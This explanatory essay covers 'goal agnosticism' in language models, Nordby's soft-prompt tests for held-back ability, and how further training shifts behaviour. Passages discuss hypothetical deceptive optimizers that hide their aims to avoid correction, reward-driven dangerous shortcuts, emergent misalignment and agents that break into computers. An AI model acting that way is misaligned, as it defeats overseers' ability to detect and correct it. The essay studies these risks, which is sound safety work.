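The network first converts each token in an ordinary prompt into a fixed list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies lists of numbers directly, and each list is called a soft token. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to make the target behaviour as likely as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. The "conditional distance" to a behaviour is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss on that behaviour below some threshold. Where there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which extra soft tokens stop helping.

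The table shows the losses for a Pythia base model with 70 million weights.

| Task | No soft prompt | 1 soft token | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token forever | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Predict ordinary text (the Pile) | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |

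Repetition is very close to what the model already does, while chess is so far from it that the loss kept falling until the prompt reached about 512 soft tokens. Even the best version had trouble producing legal moves. The model probably had no real ability at chess, only some parts that the prompt could use to produce text that looked like a game record.

#### Testing a base model for held-back ability

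The last row of the table is the most direct test of goal agnosticism because it uses the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. If the model had some other purpose that made it predict this text less well than it could, a soft prompt might improve its predictions, but none did. The results for models with 160 million and 410 million weights were similar. The 410-million-weight model had a loss of 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with one of any size tested, presumably because Nordby lacked the computing budget to train the prompts for long enough.

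The method has an advantage over asking a model questions. Gradient descent trained the network, so the same kind of procedure should be able to find whatever the network can do, and a frozen network would have great difficulty resisting it. However, the experiment covers only small models. Unfinished training also raised the loss by 0.02 nats, which limits what the experiment could detect, since rare misbehaviour can change the loss by an amount millions of times smaller.

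The test is also designed to detect a model that predicts less well than it can. A deceptive optimizer of the kind porby worries about would predict the training text as well as it could, to avoid correction, so the test would not detect it. The result is therefore evidence against one way of failing to be goal agnostic, but it provides very little evidence about the most worrying one.

#### The distance to a dangerous optimizer

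The accompanying forum post, *Soft prompts for evaluation*, describes a more ambitious use. Among other things, porby is concerned that goal agnosticism might be fragile, so that a small nudge would turn a capable predictor into a deceptive agent that resists correction. Researchers could measure the conditional distance to similar but safer behaviours to see whether it shrinks as models improve.

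This relates to porby's condition that dangerous behaviour must be negligibly likely in a random sample. Suppose only one sequence of ten ordinary tokens would produce a dangerous agent. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the probability that a random ten-token sequence matches it is about 10⁻⁴⁷. If the sequence were seventeen tokens long, the probability would fall below 10⁻⁷⁷, the standard porby takes from the SHA-256 hash. But many different prompts might work, and people don't write random tokens. If a billion billion prompts worked, the probability for ten tokens would rise to about 10⁻²⁹, and a prompt that resembled things people often write could be far more likely than that. A soft token can also hold much more information than an ordinary one, so we can't convert a count of soft tokens into a probability this way. The count is more useful for comparing models.

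#### What a negative result could establish

In the forum post, porby notes that failing to find a behaviour doesn't prove that it is absent, and that a serious attempt would need more computing power and many separately trained prompts. One way to calibrate the method would be to train an unwanted behaviour into a model on purpose and see whether soft prompts can find it. If they reliably could, failing to find a behaviour in another model would be stronger evidence that it is absent.

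Sampling has a similar limit. If a million random samples contain no dangerous behaviour, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 in a million, but we can't conclude that it is as low as 10⁻⁷⁷.

porby is frank about this asymmetry. Small experiments can't prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, according to the *FAQ*, but evidence that existing ones aren't would be "a huge update". porby even had a title ready for the forum post that would report the expected result, "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". This seems the right attitude. A series of failed attempts on larger and larger models would make goal agnosticism more plausible, because each attempt could have gone the other way, but it would never reach the standard in the definition.

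### What further training changes

Developers of commercial assistants start with a model trained to predict text and train it further, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. The resulting assistant is not a pure predictor, and it might not be goal agnostic even if the base model was.

#### Losing calibration

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that further training clearly damaged the model's calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its stated probabilities no longer matched how often it was right.

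porby thinks that this is an odd and unwanted side effect but doesn't confirm that the model had begun to seek a goal. A short calculation supports the second point. Developers commonly reward a model while penalizing it for moving away from the original, measured by KL divergence. If p is the original probability of an answer, r its average reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of such training is

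q(answer) ∝ p(answer) · exp(r/β)

Take a question with two options, where the model can tell only that A is right with probability 0.7. The base model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and β is 0.2. The average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4. The tuned model gives A a probability of 0.95, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Calibration disappears because the reward pays for choosing the likelier answer, and no hidden purpose is necessary. (This is only an illustration, since GPT-4's real rewards were more complicated.)

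porby offers a similar explanation. A single score that combines niceness and correctness lets a model trade one for the other, and anything that the score leaves out, such as calibration, can get worse for free. One proposed remedy is to label each training text separately for every quality and keep training the model only to predict. The user then asks for the labels they want. Such a model could even produce an answer that is very nice and almost entirely wrong, and porby's sample answer cheerfully explains that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers. To do this on request, the model has to keep the two qualities apart.

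#### Mild tuning and sparse rewards

In the *FAQ*, porby judged that ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading assistants of 2023, had moved slightly away from the ideal. Tuning may have built in the values of a "helpful assistant", which the base model would have adopted only when the context called for them. But porby doubted that these values were unconditional, because users could still find prompts that made the assistants drop them.

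Nordby tested how deeply such tuning changes a network by comparing TinyLlama, a small model, with the version its developers had tuned for chat. The table gives both models' losses on ordinary web text.

| Model | No soft prompt | 4 soft tokens | 64 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.310 | 2.292 | 2.285 |
| Chat | 2.334 | 2.307 | 2.294 |

Without a prompt, the chat model's loss was 0.025 nats higher than the base model's. With 64 soft tokens for each model, the gap fell to 0.009, so most of the effect of tuning on ordinary prediction could be reversed without changing the weights. But the prompted chat model still tended to fall into dialogue, and its assistant had become much more likely to go along with questionable requests. These results support porby's picture of the assistant as a fairly shallow layer on top of a predictor, at least in a model of this size after light tuning.

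porby was more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, like the walking robot's single prize for distance, which leave a model's aims and methods open. Training a network this way from scratch usually fails, because it never reaches the reward. A capable base model can succeed often enough to learn, which makes the method more useful and also more dangerous. porby suspected that the results would become useless before they became dangerous, but preferred that developers not find out.

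A negligible probability in the base model doesn't guarantee a negligible one after tuning. Suppose a base model would take some dangerous shortcut with probability 10⁻⁹, and the shortcut earns one point more than doing the task properly. By the formula for the tuned probabilities, the best possible result of training makes the shortcut as likely as the proper method once β falls to about 0.05, because e^(1/0.05) is roughly half a billion. Even for a starting probability of 10⁻⁷⁷, a β below about 0.006 would be enough. In practice, training can only reinforce what the model tries, and it would never try something that rare. But training could still reach the shortcut in stages if each partial step towards it earned a little more.

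One of porby's ideas for undoing such damage is to train a fresh predictor on the tuned model's outputs. If the tuned model behaves deceptively only in situations that never appear in those outputs, the new predictor has no examples of the deception to copy. Research on subliminal learning suggests giving the new predictor different starting weights from the tuned model's, because a student that shares its teacher's starting weights can pick up traits that don't appear in its training data.

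#### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training usually covers far fewer situations than pretraining, which removes the main protection in porby's argument about gradient descent. The two-weight chess model shows what can happen. After pretraining on chess and antichess, its shared weight s was 0 and its context weight c 2.2, so it kept pieces in chess, gave them away in antichess, and favored neither in any other game.

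Suppose a developer now trains the model on chess alone, using a player who keeps the piece only 10% of the time. The model's score in chess is s + c, which has to fall from 2.2 to −2.2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so each falls by 2.2, giving s = −2.2 and c = 0.

| Game | "Keep" after pretraining | "Keep" after tuning on chess |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.90 | 0.10 |
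| Antichess | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any other game | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model now gives pieces away in every game, including games that appeared in neither round of training. Pretraining on varied data had made its preference conditional, and a little narrow training reversed that. A large network has many more ways to confine the change to chess, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

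In 2025, Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. One possible explanation is that the model uses the same weights for the narrow task and the unrelated situations. Another is that the training changes which character the model simulates, an idea known as persona selection.

Suppose a base model assigns a 95% probability to a program's author being careful, 4% to the author being careless and 1% to the author being malicious. These three kinds of author leave security holes in 1%, 20% and 60% of their programs, respectively. After five programs in a row with holes from the same author, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that the author is malicious. An ideal predictor continuing this author's writing would then expect malice on other subjects too, such as medical advice. If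 fine-tuning on such programs builds the same inference into the model's weights, the model will write as a malicious author whatever the user asks about.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the programs come with an innocent reason for their security holes, such as a lesson on computer security. If the bad behaviour spreads because the network infers a malicious author, it shouldn't spread much in this case, because that inference would fail. If it spreads only because the same weights produce the programs and everything else the network writes, the reason would matter less.

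#### Where the aims would be

Persona selection leaves open whether anything besides the selected character has aims. The network may still be a predictor that training has restricted to one character, with all the aims belonging to that character. If so, a different context or a soft prompt should be able to replace both the character and its aims. Alternatively, the further training may have given the network an aim that it pursues through whichever character it is writing. That aim should then persist when the character changes.

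porby's definition doesn't excuse the tuned model in the first case, because a predictor fixed to one character is no longer goal agnostic as a whole. But the difference matters in practice. Developers could deal with a bad character by selecting a better one, whereas an aim outside the character might survive the change and be harder to notice.

Unauthorized actions by commercial AI agents don't show whether base models are goal agnostic, because developers have trained these agents further and given them instructions and tools. An agent that breaks into a computer might be pursuing an aim that the further training created or playing a character that its instructions suggested. In either case, its base model could have been goal agnostic.
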